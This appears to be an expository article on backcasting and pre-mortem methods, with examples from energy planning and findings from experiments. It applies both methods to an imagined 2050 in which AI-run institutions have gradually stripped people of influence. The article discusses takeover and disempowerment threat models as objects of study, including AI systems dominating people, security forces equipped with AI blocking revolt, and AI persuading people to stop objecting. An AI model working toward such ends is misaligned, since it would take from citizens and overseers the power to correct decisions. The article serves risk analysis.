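# Backcasting and pre-mortems from imagined states of human disempowerment

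## Reasoning backward from a future in which humans have lost influence

Backward reasoning starts from an imagined future outcome and works back to what could have caused it. Forecasters instead start from present conditions and known causes and estimate what they will produce. Most scenario writing works forward, as Mander and colleagues (2008) noted in *Energy Policy*. But planners, project managers, intelligence analysts and safety engineers all have procedures for reasoning backward, and some writers on AI risk now apply the same approach to a future in which people have lost meaningful influence over their societies.

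A hypothetical case shows how working backward differs from forecasting. Suppose that in 2026 a city gives an AI system the job of deciding housing claims. A forecaster starts with that year's staff numbers, error rate and budget, and might predict faster decisions, fewer caseworkers and more appeals. An analyst working backward starts in 2050, assumes that no appeal has overturned a decision for ten years, and asks what had to be true just before that. Perhaps the appeals panel relied on the same system to summarize each file. Before that, perhaps the last caseworkers who could judge a file unaided had retired, and the city had stopped training new ones because the system made so few mistakes. Nothing in the forecast was wrong, but it left out the training budget.

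### Backcasting, pre-mortem and prospective hindsight

Backcasting means specifying a future state and working backward to the steps that would connect it to the present. *Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026) traces the method to scientists and planners of the 1970s who wanted an alternative to extrapolating trends. The future is normally one that people want, and the definition the paper adopts includes the word "desirable". An analyst can also apply the procedure to an unwanted future and look for steps to block. The result is then harder to check, because the analyst hopes the path will never be followed, whereas a planner who backcasts to an energy system without fossil fuels can start down the path and see whether it leads where expected.

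In a pre-mortem, the members of a group assume that their plan has already failed, and each writes down reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the exercise, and in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) he contrasts it with the ordinary critique session, where people discuss what might go wrong rather than what did. He recommends it partly because people who would otherwise keep quiet about their doubts can voice them once the group assumes failure. A pre-mortem also needs a plan that somebody is responsible for. Losing influence over society is an outcome rather than anyone's plan, so anyone applying the exercise to it has to pick a plan first, such as a government's scheme for overseeing AI, and assume that it failed.

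Both exercises depend on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Klein takes the idea from 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. An air-crash investigator can check a suspected cause against the wreckage, but an imagined event leaves no evidence, so any check on the explanation has to come from somewhere else.

### Disempowerment, extinction and collapse

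Human disempowerment is the lasting loss of people's practical ability to change consequential decisions about their society, even if they live on in comfort. The literature uses the word for several different losses. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes domination (AI systems hold illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people lose the capacity to build a good day-to-day life) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization). Disenfranchisement is closest to the definition above. These losses don't always occur together. People with enough food, decent housing, friends and hobbies are not incapacitated, but they could still be thoroughly disenfranchised.

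Extinction is a different outcome from disempowerment. It brings disenfranchisement with it, as Bales points out, because humans who don't exist can't influence anything, but humans can also lose influence and survive. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers events that kill all or almost all humans, and an account of such an event has to explain the deaths. An account of disempowerment has to explain instead why billions of living people, many of them educated and presumably some of them angry, cannot get a decision changed.

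Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organizational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain present civilization. They describe future states using three quantities, $(S_{\text{bio}}, C_{\text{civ}}, H_{\text{agency}})$, which represent biological survival, civilizational capacity and meaningful human agency. Extinction reduces the first to zero. Collapse lowers the second, though many people may survive and may have a good chance of rebuilding. In disempowerment without extinction or collapse, survival and capacity stay high while $H_{\text{agency}}$ falls toward zero. They say they have no calibrated scale for agency, so the notation only distinguishes the outcomes. Because evidence about one quantity is not evidence about another, the notation also helps avoid the common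 mistake of inferring that AI could permanently end human influence from the claim that it could do great damage.

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that humans could lose influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have always needed human labor and thought. As AI supplies both, they argue, that need weakens, and the systems can drift away from what people want without anyone intending it. The early steps may look like successes. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a financial firm whose AI trading systems beat its human traders, which encourages competitors to adopt such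 systems too. A forecaster who examines each step may find each one reasonable, and because there is no crash or coup to forecast, there is no clear point at which to raise an alarm. Assuming the end state at least gives the analyst something definite to explain.

### The reference end state

The following end state is an illustration and not a prediction:

> In 2050, elections, courts and markets still operate, and most people live comfortably. But for the past ten years, no realistic peaceful procedure has let people change a consequential decision made by AI-run institutions.

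The imagined future resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth and the outward forms of democracy while their influence shrinks. Each part of this description rules out some possible paths to that future.

| Clause | Admits | Excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 2050 | Losses that build up over years | Paths that need a century; stories with no date |
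| Elections, courts and markets still operate | Institutions that keep their form and lose their effect | Extinction, collapse, a coup that abolishes elections |
| Most people live comfortably | Generous redistribution; a poor minority | Mass hunger or destitution |
| For ten years | A loss that outlasts several governments | One lost election, a slow lawsuit, a short emergency |
| No realistic peaceful procedure | Rights to vote, sue, strike or boycott that no longer alter anything | Any society where one of these still works, even slowly |
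| A consequential decision made by AI-run institutions | Decisions on budgets, policing, credit or energy | Trivial complaints; rule by a few people who use AI as a tool |

Together, the date and the ten-year clause imply that humans had already lost influence by 2040. A path starting in 2026 therefore has about fourteen years to reach that point, which is short enough to rule some paths out. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a very similar future, in which people still vote but no longer have real power. In its simulations, institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt the usual safeguards. Even if the simulated period had started in 2026, the fastest run would reach that point in 2041, a year too late. Dating the end state makes this comparison possible, but the figures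 deserve little weight as estimates because they come from a single-author workshop paper about a speculative future.

Sienicki and Sienicki hold that a finite interruption of control is not permanent disempowerment, and that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. The reference end state, which covers only ten years, is therefore weaker than the "effectively irreversible" loss that worries Kulveit and colleagues. It is deliberately weaker, because an observer in 2050 could check a ten-year record but not permanence. Even a convincing path to the reference end state would need a further argument to show that it leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

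The word "let" is also a problem, because a decade without one reversed decision could mean that nobody objected. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent AI systems run well. In such a society, there might be no successful challenges because nobody brings any. So the clause has to assume that many voters, litigants and strikers seriously tried to reverse decisions during those ten years and failed. This reading leaves out one worrying case, in which AI systems have talked the population out of objecting. Bales treats shaping people's preferences as closely related to disenfranchisement but not an instance of it, and the same distinction seems sensible here, if slightly uncomfortable.

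"Peaceful" allows for the possibility that a revolt might still succeed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI-equipped security forces could prevent that too, but the reference end state does not depend on it. "AI-run" has to mean that no small group of humans can reverse the decision either. If a dozen owners could reverse it, the society would be an oligarchy, which is a more familiar kind of bad outcome and would have different causes.

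A looser wording, such as "by 2050 humans have lost control to AI", would cover both extinction and a military coup that relied on drones. It would arguably cover the present too, since Kulveit and colleagues observe that automated systems already make some choices in product recommendation, trading and logistics, and few people could get one of those choices changed. When nearly any story ends in the assumed state, a story's ending there is no evidence that its author has found a cause.

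A story can count as a path under the loose wording but fail under the stricter one. One familiar example is the story in which AI replaces most office workers and incomes collapse. Under the stricter wording, its author must also explain why most people are still comfortable in 2050, presumably because of redistribution, and why those people, who still hold elections, could not vote through a tax, a ban or a human veto at any time after 2040. If the author can't explain the second point, the story ends at mass unemployment, which might be terrible but is some way short of the reference end state.

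### Discovery or prior belief

Does assuming an outcome reveal real causal paths to it, or does it mainly return what the analyst already believed?

Backward reasoning may find causes that forward reasoning misses. A forecaster keeps whatever looks likely at each step, and so drops an odd or embarrassing link early, along with everything that depends on it. Someone who has to explain a given outcome must keep searching until they find a cause, and may trace the outcome back to the city's training budget. Klein reports that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30 percent, but the 1989 research behind that figure is the only study he cites. In *The premortem*, Collins describes the academic literature on the method as thin.

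Skeptics answer that backward reasoning repackages what the analyst already believed. An analyst who assumes the end state also assumes the failure of every counter-mechanism, meaning any social process, such as protest, regulation or refusal to adopt, that would slow or reverse the path to it. It is then easy to leave these processes out without explaining why they failed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a closely related complaint about gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. In his reading, the feedback in them only reinforces the danger, and societies slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states, markets and culture could keep one another in check, and argue that such checks can backfire. Jedlička is also criticizing what the scenarios contain,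 not the direction of reasoning, but assuming the outcome would tend to produce the same omission. In the housing case, the backward chain includes no 2035 court ruling that ordered the city to keep trained caseworkers, and a reader can't tell from the chain whether the analyst judged such a ruling unlikely or never thought of it.

Prior beliefs can also bias a backcast through the choice of end state. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises officials to map a range of possible futures in a separate exercise before they backcast, so that they don't choose a future that merely extends the present. The reference end state is vulnerable to a similar problem. It so closely resembles relative disempowerment that an analyst who works backward from it may arrive at the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and mistake the match for confirmation.

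Working backward can be useful even if it only reveals the analyst's own beliefs. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (2025) describes a computer security method in which organizations work backward from plausible future states to identify the assumptions behind their sense of safety, in a form they can test. But this is a more modest use than discovering causes, and it only works if the analyst recognizes the result as an assumption.

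Reasoning backward would count as discovery if it led people to name a cause that others with the same facts missed when reasoning forward, and if later events or records confirmed that cause. If the paths depend on who takes part and hardly at all on the facts, that would suggest the exercise is repackaging existing ideas. Neither finding would settle how likely the end state is, because the probability of a path given its outcome is not the probability of the outcome.

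## Energy planning in the 1970s and 1980s, where backcasting began

Backcasting grew out of distrust of energy forecasts. In the early 1970s, planners usually estimated future energy demand by extending past trends. According to Quist's doctoral thesis on the method, *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (2007), these forecasts had consumption rising rapidly and relied on large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to supply it. But demand depends partly on policy, so extending past trends leaves out the option of using less. Insulation standards and fuel taxes affect how much energy a country uses, and a government that has borrowed money to build power stations has a reason to encourage electricity use.

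The American energy analyst Amory Lovins made that option famous in "Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?", an essay in the October 1976 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He contrasted a "hard" path of continually expanding large, centralized energy supply with a "soft" path of low demand and renewable energy, and argued that a country could not follow both because commitments to one would rule out the other. The studies that followed started from a low-energy society and examined how a country could become one. According to *Consolidating backcasting*, a review of the field by Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), Lovins called this approach "backward-looking analysis" in 1977.

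The Canadian researcher John Robinson coined the word "backcasting" in *Energy backcasting* (1982). Quist reports that this paper turned Lovins's principles into a six-step procedure for energy and electricity. In the central step, the analyst modelled the economy in the final year and derived a matching scenario of energy demand. Reference works often credit the fundamentals of the method instead to Robinson's later paper, *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990), which extended it to environment and development problems generally, over periods of 20 to 100 years. Later researchers mostly adapted that version. Forecasters were already starting from goals in the 1960s, when "normative forecasting" meant choosing a goal for technology, such as a moon landing, and working out what it required.

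### Robinson's steps in an energy example

Quist lists six steps in the 1990 method. Kishita and colleagues say there are seven but list only six. Splitting scenario construction into the end state and the path gives seven, and the example below follows that order. The country and its figures are invented, and energy is in petajoules (PJ) a year.

1. Determine the objectives. In 1982, a government wants to know whether the country could run entirely on renewable energy by 2022, and what that would involve.
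2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. The target is no oil, coal, gas or nuclear power in 2022. The main constraint is that the country's rivers, wind, forests and sunlight can supply at most 900 PJ.
3. Describe the present system and its material flows. Homes use 400 PJ, industry 350 and transport 250, which makes 1,000 in total. If this grew by 3 percent a year, as a trend forecast might have it, the country would need about 3,260 PJ in 2022.
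4. Specify the external variables, meaning the conditions that the planners take as given. By 2022 the population grows by 20 percent, industrial output doubles and travel increases by half.
5. Construct the end state. The planners assume that better insulation and appliances halve household energy use per person, and that industry and transport each use 40 percent less energy per unit of output or travel. Demand in 2022 is then $400(1.2)(0.5) + 350(2)(0.6) + 250(1.5)(0.6) = 240 + 420 + 225 = 885$ PJ, just under the limit.
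6. Construct the path. The country has four million homes to insulate. If builders can manage 100,000 a year, they need forty years and must start at once. If they start in 1992, they need to insulate about 133,000 a year.
7. Analyze the impacts. At $3,000 a home, insulation costs $12 billion, or $300 million a year. The planners also have to consider what happens to coal miners. If the government can't accept the results, the planners return to the end state and change it.

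Robinson expected planners to repeat the scenario steps to reduce harmful effects and remove physical inconsistencies. In the example, the inconsistencies are easy to find. If insulation and appliances cut household use per person by 40 percent instead of 50 percent, homes need 288 PJ, the total rises to 933 PJ, and the chosen future is impossible without some other change.

So an optimist and a pessimist about insulation would reach opposite conclusions by the same method. In that sense, a backcast's conclusion reflects what its author already believed. But the two would know exactly which number they disagreed about, and they could test it by insulating a few hundred homes and reading the meters. They would also learn when the building work had to start, which neither may have considered before.

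Only the sixth step clearly reasons backward from 2022, and the planners are constrained mostly by having to balance supply and demand. Quist notes that Robinson's procedure has no separate backcasting step, because Robinson uses the word for the whole approach. Two later procedures do have such a step, but their descriptions name no methods or tools for it, and Quist suggests that it is underdeveloped. Robinson also doesn't specify who sets the goals. In the example, somebody excluded nuclear power in step two, and no later step would require the planners to defend that choice.

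### What a backcast tests, and when it suits a problem

The transport researchers Geurs and van Wee quote Robinson's definition of backcasting as concerned "not with what futures are likely to happen" but with how people can attain desirable ones. A backcast determines whether a future is physically feasible and which policies would be needed to reach it. According to Quist, Robinson wanted to compare futures by their relative feasibility and by their social, environmental and political implications, not to produce blueprints. A government might therefore run the example again with nuclear power allowed and see which version costs more or puts more miners out of work.

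The 885 PJ result does not show how likely the country is to insulate four million homes. Even if the chance were 2 percent, the result would still be useful, because a minister who had thought the target impossible would learn that meeting it was a matter of choice.

According to Quist's summary of Karl Dreborg's "Essence of Backcasting" (1996), backcasting is most useful for complex, persistent problems that require major change, where dominant trends are part of the problem and markets fail to deal with externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside a transaction. The time horizon also has to be long enough for radical alternatives to develop. Dreborg argued that forecasts based on dominant trends are unlikely to produce solutions that break those trends, and that people's sense of what is possible can be an obstacle to change.

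Other Swedish researchers gave forecasts a larger role. In Quist's account, Höjer and Mattsson (2000) treat forecasting and backcasting as complementary. They first compare the desired future with the most reliable forecasts, and backcast only if the country looks unlikely to get there anyway. They also use models and forecasting tools to quantify the consequences of the measures along the path. This seems a sensible change, since a path that looks workable in outline may depend on a rate of building or investment that nobody has ever achieved.

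Human disempowerment meets several of Dreborg's conditions. A company that automates a decision doesn't bear the resulting loss of citizens' influence, and the trend toward automation is part of the problem. The time horizon fits less well. Kishita and colleagues give 40 to 50 years as typical for redesigning an energy system, and Robinson's range starts at 20 years, but a path to the reference end state covers only about 14.

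### Whether backcasting projects changed policy

Kishita and colleagues found 753 papers on backcasting from 1973 to 2022, but far fewer researchers checked what happened after the projects ended. Quist wrote in 2007 that the field had rather neglected follow-up, and that the evaluations he knew of looked at the process, the results or the first few years.

Some of the early work had only a loose connection to government. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, write that backcasting identifies plausible and distinct futures but is often weakly linked to current policy-making. One response was to involve the people who would have to act. A Dutch government programme on sustainable technology, which ran from 1993 to 2001, involved companies, researchers, officials and public interest groups. It aimed to meet people's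 needs by 2040 with a twentieth of the environmental burden, and its last two steps were cooperation agreements and a research agenda. The organizers of a related project on households found follow-up very difficult even with such participation.

Quist's thesis examined three participatory projects, on protein foods, household nutrition and rural land use, seven to ten years after they finished. He reports that the amount of follow-up such projects achieve after five to ten years varies considerably. He had worked on meat alternatives within the Dutch programme and had conducted a backcasting experiment on household nutrition, which presumably gave him good access to the participants but also a stake in the findings. It is also hard to attribute later developments to the projects, because people who join a project on meat substitutes may already want to develop them, and we can't observe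 what would have happened in the Netherlands without the workshops.

The European Environment Agency reviewed evaluations of scenarios in general and found little compelling evidence for the large benefits often claimed for them, though the limited research on impacts suggests that scenarios can improve individual learning and make decisions more robust. Backcasting may therefore have changed some policies, but the evidence is too thin to show how often. The agency also found that scenarios have less impact when they identify threats for which there is no viable response. This is discouraging for backcasting from disempowerment, which could easily end with such a threat.

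### When the end state is one to avoid

Backcasters have long allowed for unwanted futures. Quist cites a passage in Robinson's 1990 paper that extends the method to avoiding or anticipating them. Threatcasting and the "Day After" exercises also start from threats. But all four procedures that Quist compares in detail, including Robinson's, construct desirable futures. Substituting an unwanted future changes what the analyst can do with a finished path.

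An energy planner may have needed to find only one workable path to a desired future, but avoiding an unwanted future requires blocking every likely path to it. Suppose ten independent paths lead to a bad outcome and each has a 5 percent chance of occurring. The chance that at least one occurs is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. If an analyst finds one of these paths and persuades a government to block it completely, the risk falls to about 37 percent.

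Blocking one step reduces the risk more if several paths share it. If six of the ten paths require the same step, blocking it leaves four paths and a risk of about 19 percent. The ten paths would then no longer be independent, so the starting risk would be somewhat below 40 percent. This is a good reason to construct many paths to an unwanted future and look for steps they share, instead of refining the most vivid one.

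Learning that a future is possible helps people much more when they want that future, because they can then choose it. Almost any unwanted future is possible in the same sense, so finding one path to it reveals little. For example, every government in Europe could abolish its courts next year without violating a law of physics, but that possibility doesn't deserve much attention. This difference remains even though avoiding one future logically means reaching another, and even though an energy plan can also fail in many ways that its planners have to prevent.

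Feasibility alone is therefore a poor measure of danger, and anyone assessing a danger also needs the likelihoods that Robinson set aside. Kishita and colleagues describe a common division of scenario studies by the question they answer: what will happen, what can happen, or how people can reach a specific target. They associate likelihood and causality with the first question, while backcasting traditionally answers the third. An analyst who backcasts from disempowerment therefore still needs to forecast, because telling a government how worried to be requires an answer to the first question.

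Intention is another difference. In Quist's version of the method, participants work out what has to change, how, and who has to do it. In the insulation programme, the ministry, the builders and the homeowners all know what they are working toward. *Backcasting* (2026), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), notes that a scenario becomes more likely if enough people work toward it. In gradual disempowerment, someone still takes each step, such as a city manager who buys a system to clear a backlog, but these people need not want the end state or even have heard of it. The analyst has to explain every step by a more immediate motive, such as cost or competition, and show why those motives keep leading in the same direction for fourteen years.

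### Robinson's steps and the reference end state

Applied to the reference end state, Robinson's steps carry over unevenly.

| Step | Content for the reference end state | Does it carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | Find steps that someone could block before 2040 | Yes |
| Goals, constraints and targets | Use the clauses of the end state as constraints | Partly, because influence has no agreed unit |
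| Present system | List which decisions people can change in 2026, how, and how often they succeed | Partly, from records of appeals, lawsuits and votes |
| External variables | Hold AI progress and rivalry between states fixed | Poorly, because politics can affect both |
| End state | Describe how institutions work in 2050 | Yes as a description, but with no energy balance to test it |
| Path | Date each step and give a motive for it | Only if the analyst also explains why nobody reversed it |
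| Impacts | Estimate the cost of blocking each step | Only in this changed form, since the harm is already in the definition |

Choosing external variables can look routine while hiding an important assumption. An energy planner can take population growth as given because insulation hardly affects it. But an analyst of disempowerment who takes weak regulation as given has assumed away something that could counteract disempowerment. The analyst must include regulation, protest and refusal to adopt in the path and explain what happened to them.

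A deeper problem is that a story about lost influence has no equivalent of the energy balance, where supply must meet demand, so it can contain a bad assumption without failing. In the invented country, one overoptimistic assumption pushed demand above supply and the scenario failed. Some partial substitutes exist, and counts of trained staff are probably the most promising.

Suppose a finance ministry has 200 analysts in 2030 and needs 80 to draft a budget without AI. It stops hiring, and a tenth of the remaining analysts leave each year. By 2039 about 77 are left. When a party wins the 2040 election on a promise to take back control of the budget, the ministry can't draft one without AI. If hiring stops in 2032 instead, the ministry keeps enough analysts until 2041, which is too late to match the reference end state. Ten recruits a year would keep the number above 100 indefinitely.

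These figures are invented, like the petajoules, but anyone could replace them with a real ministry's staff records. Working back from the failed promise also leads to a step that somebody could easily block. The example doesn't explain why the ministry would go nine years without hiring, or why the new government couldn't recruit analysts from universities or borrow them from a bank. It also covers only one ministry, while the reference end state requires the same loss in courts, policing, credit and energy at about the same time.

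## Klein's pre-mortem and the experiments that tested it

Klein's pre-mortem is a way of getting people to share their doubts about a plan before it goes ahead. For example, a finance ministry's staff could probably suggest several reasons why it would hire nobody for nine years, which an outside analyst may struggle to explain, but they might not mention those reasons while the minister is in the room.

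### The procedure and the reasons for it

A typical session, as Klein describes it, runs as follows.

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of, including reasons they would normally be too tactful to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they keep going until the list contains everyone's reasons.
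5. After the session, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing algorithms for military air-campaign planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field, so it would take hours to run when users needed quick results. The developers had already built a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut, and by Klein's account the project was highly successful.

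Somebody on that team already knew about the laptops, somebody else already had the solution, and the exercise got them to speak. In another of Klein's examples, an executive at a large company suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest waned when the CEO retired. This was more of a guess, since nobody could have looked it up. The two cases in which Klein says a team fixed its plan both involve facts that people already knew, whereas a pre-mortem set in 2050 would consist mostly of guesses.

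Klein mainly argues that the exercise makes dissent safe, since anyone who describes a weakness is only doing the assigned task. McDermott (2023), on a blog of the research organization MITRE, recalls how Klein demonstrated people's reluctance to voice doubts at a masterclass in 2022. He gave participants time to review the workshop agenda and then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events.

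In a later version of the procedure, from McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the leader asks the team to look six months ahead into "an infallible crystal ball" and reads out the first reason for failure to show that honesty is welcome. According to the article, team members sometimes compete to raise the most worrying issue. This gets people to speak up, but it may favor the most worrying reasons over the most likely ones.

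Klein also argues that when people assume failure, they think of more causes and more concrete ones. They might name a particular event, for instance, instead of saying that costs could rise. His evidence is the 30 percent figure.

### The source of the 30 percent figure

Klein claims a 30 percent gain in people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons, but the 1989 paper he cites does not support the word "correctly". Collins reports that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave about 30 percent more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might occur. They did not assess the quality of the reasons.

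Suppose a team lists ten reasons why a project might fail, and four of them are right. If assuming failure lengthens the list to thirteen and the extra three are wrong, the team has 30 percent more reasons but no more correct ones, and the share that are correct falls from 40 percent to 31 percent. If one of the extra reasons is right and the team can act on it, the longer list may still be well worth having. The 1989 result doesn't show which of these happens.

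The longer lists could have come from placing the event in the past or from presenting it as certain, since saying that an employee "has quit" does both. Mitchell and colleagues varied timing and certainty separately, which required some odd-sounding combinations, such as an employee who will definitely quit in six months or one who may or may not have quit already. Certainty appears to explain most of the increase in reasons. Sure outcomes also drew a larger share of reasons about specific actions and incidents, which fits Klein's claim about concrete causes, although a concrete reason can be just as wrong as a vague one.

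The useful part of the instruction "it is 2050, and people have lost their influence" is probably the second half. The date still helps an analyst rule out paths that would take too long. But a review by Leaf Van Boven, Eugene Caruso and Sam Maglio, summarized by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), concludes that people think about the past and the future differently because they hold different assumptions about them. People who imagine 2050 as past still know that it hasn't happened, so there is little reason to think that pretending to look back gives them a historian's view.

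### Confidence in the plan

Later researchers mostly measured how a pre-mortem affects people's confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Collins reports that the students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then came up with solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

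Nobody knew whether the lockdown plan would have worked, so the experiment can't show whether the students' judgment improved. If the plan was sound, the exercise made them less accurate. People tend to be overconfident about their plans, so lowering their confidence probably helps on average, but that inference comes from other research, not this experiment.

In their 2020 poster *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott added a group that imagined success. They told 53 students about a plan to deal with a possible security breach at their university. The plan gave everyone five days to change their email password. One group imagined that the plan had completely failed, another imagined that it had completely succeeded, and both gave reasons for the outcome. A control group did an unrelated task. The students rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after these tasks.

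Only the pre-mortem group differed from the control group, and its confidence fell more than the other two groups' did (F = 4.02, p = .024). Since the imagined success was just as certain as the imagined failure, certainty alone can't explain the drop. Presumably people find a failure more likely once they have explained it. In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference between people who did a pre-mortem alone and those who did one in a group. With so few participants, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

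The poster also concludes that the procedure led to "better idea generation", but it reports results only for confidence and understanding and leaves the study of reasons and solutions to later work.

### Risks checked against a real case

To score a reason as correct, researchers need an event that really happened and whose causes are established. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closest to meeting this requirement. The experiment tested whether a pre-mortem helps people find black swans, the term Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, uses for unprecedented, hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks.

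According to Collins, Gallop and colleagues randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team received the same scenario, in which engineers were to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the plan. A panel of senior faculty members then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used, and counted it as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both. Because the scenario came from a historical case, the panel could also check whether a team had named the risks that people had missed at the time.

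The pre-mortem teams identified significantly more quality risks and were better at naming the missed ones. They also proposed more effective changes to the plan. This is the best evidence that assuming failure can help people find real causes, because the causes were taken from what actually happened rather than from the participants.

But this is only one scenario, and 101 people in teams of four to six make between 17 and 25 teams, or roughly ten on each side of the comparison. Scoring answers against what actually happened also gives credit for hits without penalizing false alarms. A team that names twenty hidden disasters has a good chance of including the right one, especially in a case that is interesting because it contained a hidden disaster. The plausibility scores partly correct for this, though they are only the panel's opinion. In a hundred ordinary engineering projects, most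 of the clever risks identified with the same technique might never materialize.

Two reports from outside the laboratory are also favorable. *Premortem light* describes a field test of a quicker version of the pre-mortem. Teams used it for half of a series of challenges and their usual way of evaluating plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, they made better plans, fixated less while solving problems and made fewer errors, without taking longer overall. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 real pre-mortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and concluded that the technique had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. This review deserves less weight than the field test because it is a "best practice" submission and because the field test compared the same teams with and without the technique.

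In both cases, the people who imagined the failure were about to carry out the plan. They could act on a good reason for the failure almost at once and would soon see whether doing so had helped.

### Tests with language models

Language models make it easy to run many pre-mortems on questions that are soon resolved. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024. For the pre-mortem prompt, the model had to imagine that a year had passed and the outcome had occurred, then imagine that it had not, and explain each result.

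Schoenegger and colleagues measured accuracy by Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. In the main analysis, the pre-mortem prompt lowered the score by 0.008, an improvement that could easily have been due to chance (p = .40). A simpler analysis found a significant improvement, but it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of prompts they had tested. When they combined the pre-mortem with another prompt about imagined scenarios, the score was 0.004 worse than with no special instructions, a difference that could also easily have been due to chance.

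Newer models might respond differently. Klein wanted the exercise to produce reasons rather than a probability, so a prompt could still be useful for that even if it didn't improve forecasts.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) looked at reasons more directly. It calls a question a crux if a model's forecasts of the same event disagree about it and a different answer might have changed the conclusion. In a forecast of whether an airline will go bankrupt, for example, a crux might be how much a rival's recent bankruptcy matters. The researchers collected repeated forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, and compared pairs of forecasts to find the cruxes. Separately, they asked a model to name the cruxes in advance, using 11 prompts for the Metaculus events, one of which was a pre-mortem.

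The researchers pooled the two lists, grouped questions that meant the same thing, and calculated the percentage of groups that contained questions from both lists. For the basketball games, this was 13.4 percent, compared with an average of 39.2 percent when they kept the groups but randomly reshuffled which list each question belonged to. For Metaculus, the figures were 39.9 and 70.9 percent. The questions the model predicted would matter were therefore largely different from the ones its forecasts actually differed on.

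Reber and colleagues pooled the answers to the prompts, so the result doesn't show how the pre-mortem performed on its own. On Metaculus, the model that named the cruxes saw only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. In the basketball test, though, the model read the same scouting reports that the forecasts used, and the gap remained. The researchers also compared the predicted cruxes with a model's later disagreements, not with the causes of the real outcomes, so a crux named in advance could be important even if no forecast disagreed about it.

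Repetition seems to help. In the basketball test, five of the nine forecasts of a game together contained 61 percent of the cruxes found across all nine, and seven contained 83 percent. An analyst who asks a model for one explanation of disempowerment, and then asks what it depends on, will probably miss much of what a second or third attempt would reveal. Klein's rule that everyone writes alone before anyone speaks looks sensible for the same reason.

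*InvThink* (2025) uses what it calls "premortem reasoning" for a different purpose, to make a model's answers safer. The model lists possible harms, their consequences and ways to prevent them before it answers a user. Even if the answers became safer, that would be little evidence about whether the model is right about what would cause the harms it imagines.

### A pre-mortem of an oversight plan

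No one manages disempowerment as a project, so a pre-mortem of it has to start from a narrower plan. Suppose that in 2026 a government adopts a plan requiring any agency that lets AI decide people's benefits, credit or policing to keep an appeals office whose staff can reverse the decision. The leader of the pre-mortem gathers the people responsible for the plan and says, "It is 2050. The appeals offices are still open, but for ten years neither they nor any election, lawsuit or strike has reversed a consequential decision. Why did our plan fail?"

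The session and its answers are invented.

| Who | Reason for the failure | What the team could change in 2026 | What someone could check by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals officer | Staff had eight minutes a file, so they relied on the AI system's summary | Set a minimum time and require staff to read a sample of original files | How often staff open the original file |
| Budget official | The treasury saw few reversals, decided that the offices weren't needed and cut them | Fund the offices by the number of AI decisions, not the number of reversals | Staff per 100,000 decisions |
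| Procurement manager | The contract let the supplier keep its records secret, so nobody could prove an error | Require access to records in every contract | How many appellants obtain the records |
| Judge | Courts assumed that the appeals offices were the experts and stopped looking at the facts | Give courts an explicit duty to review the facts | How often courts overrule the offices |
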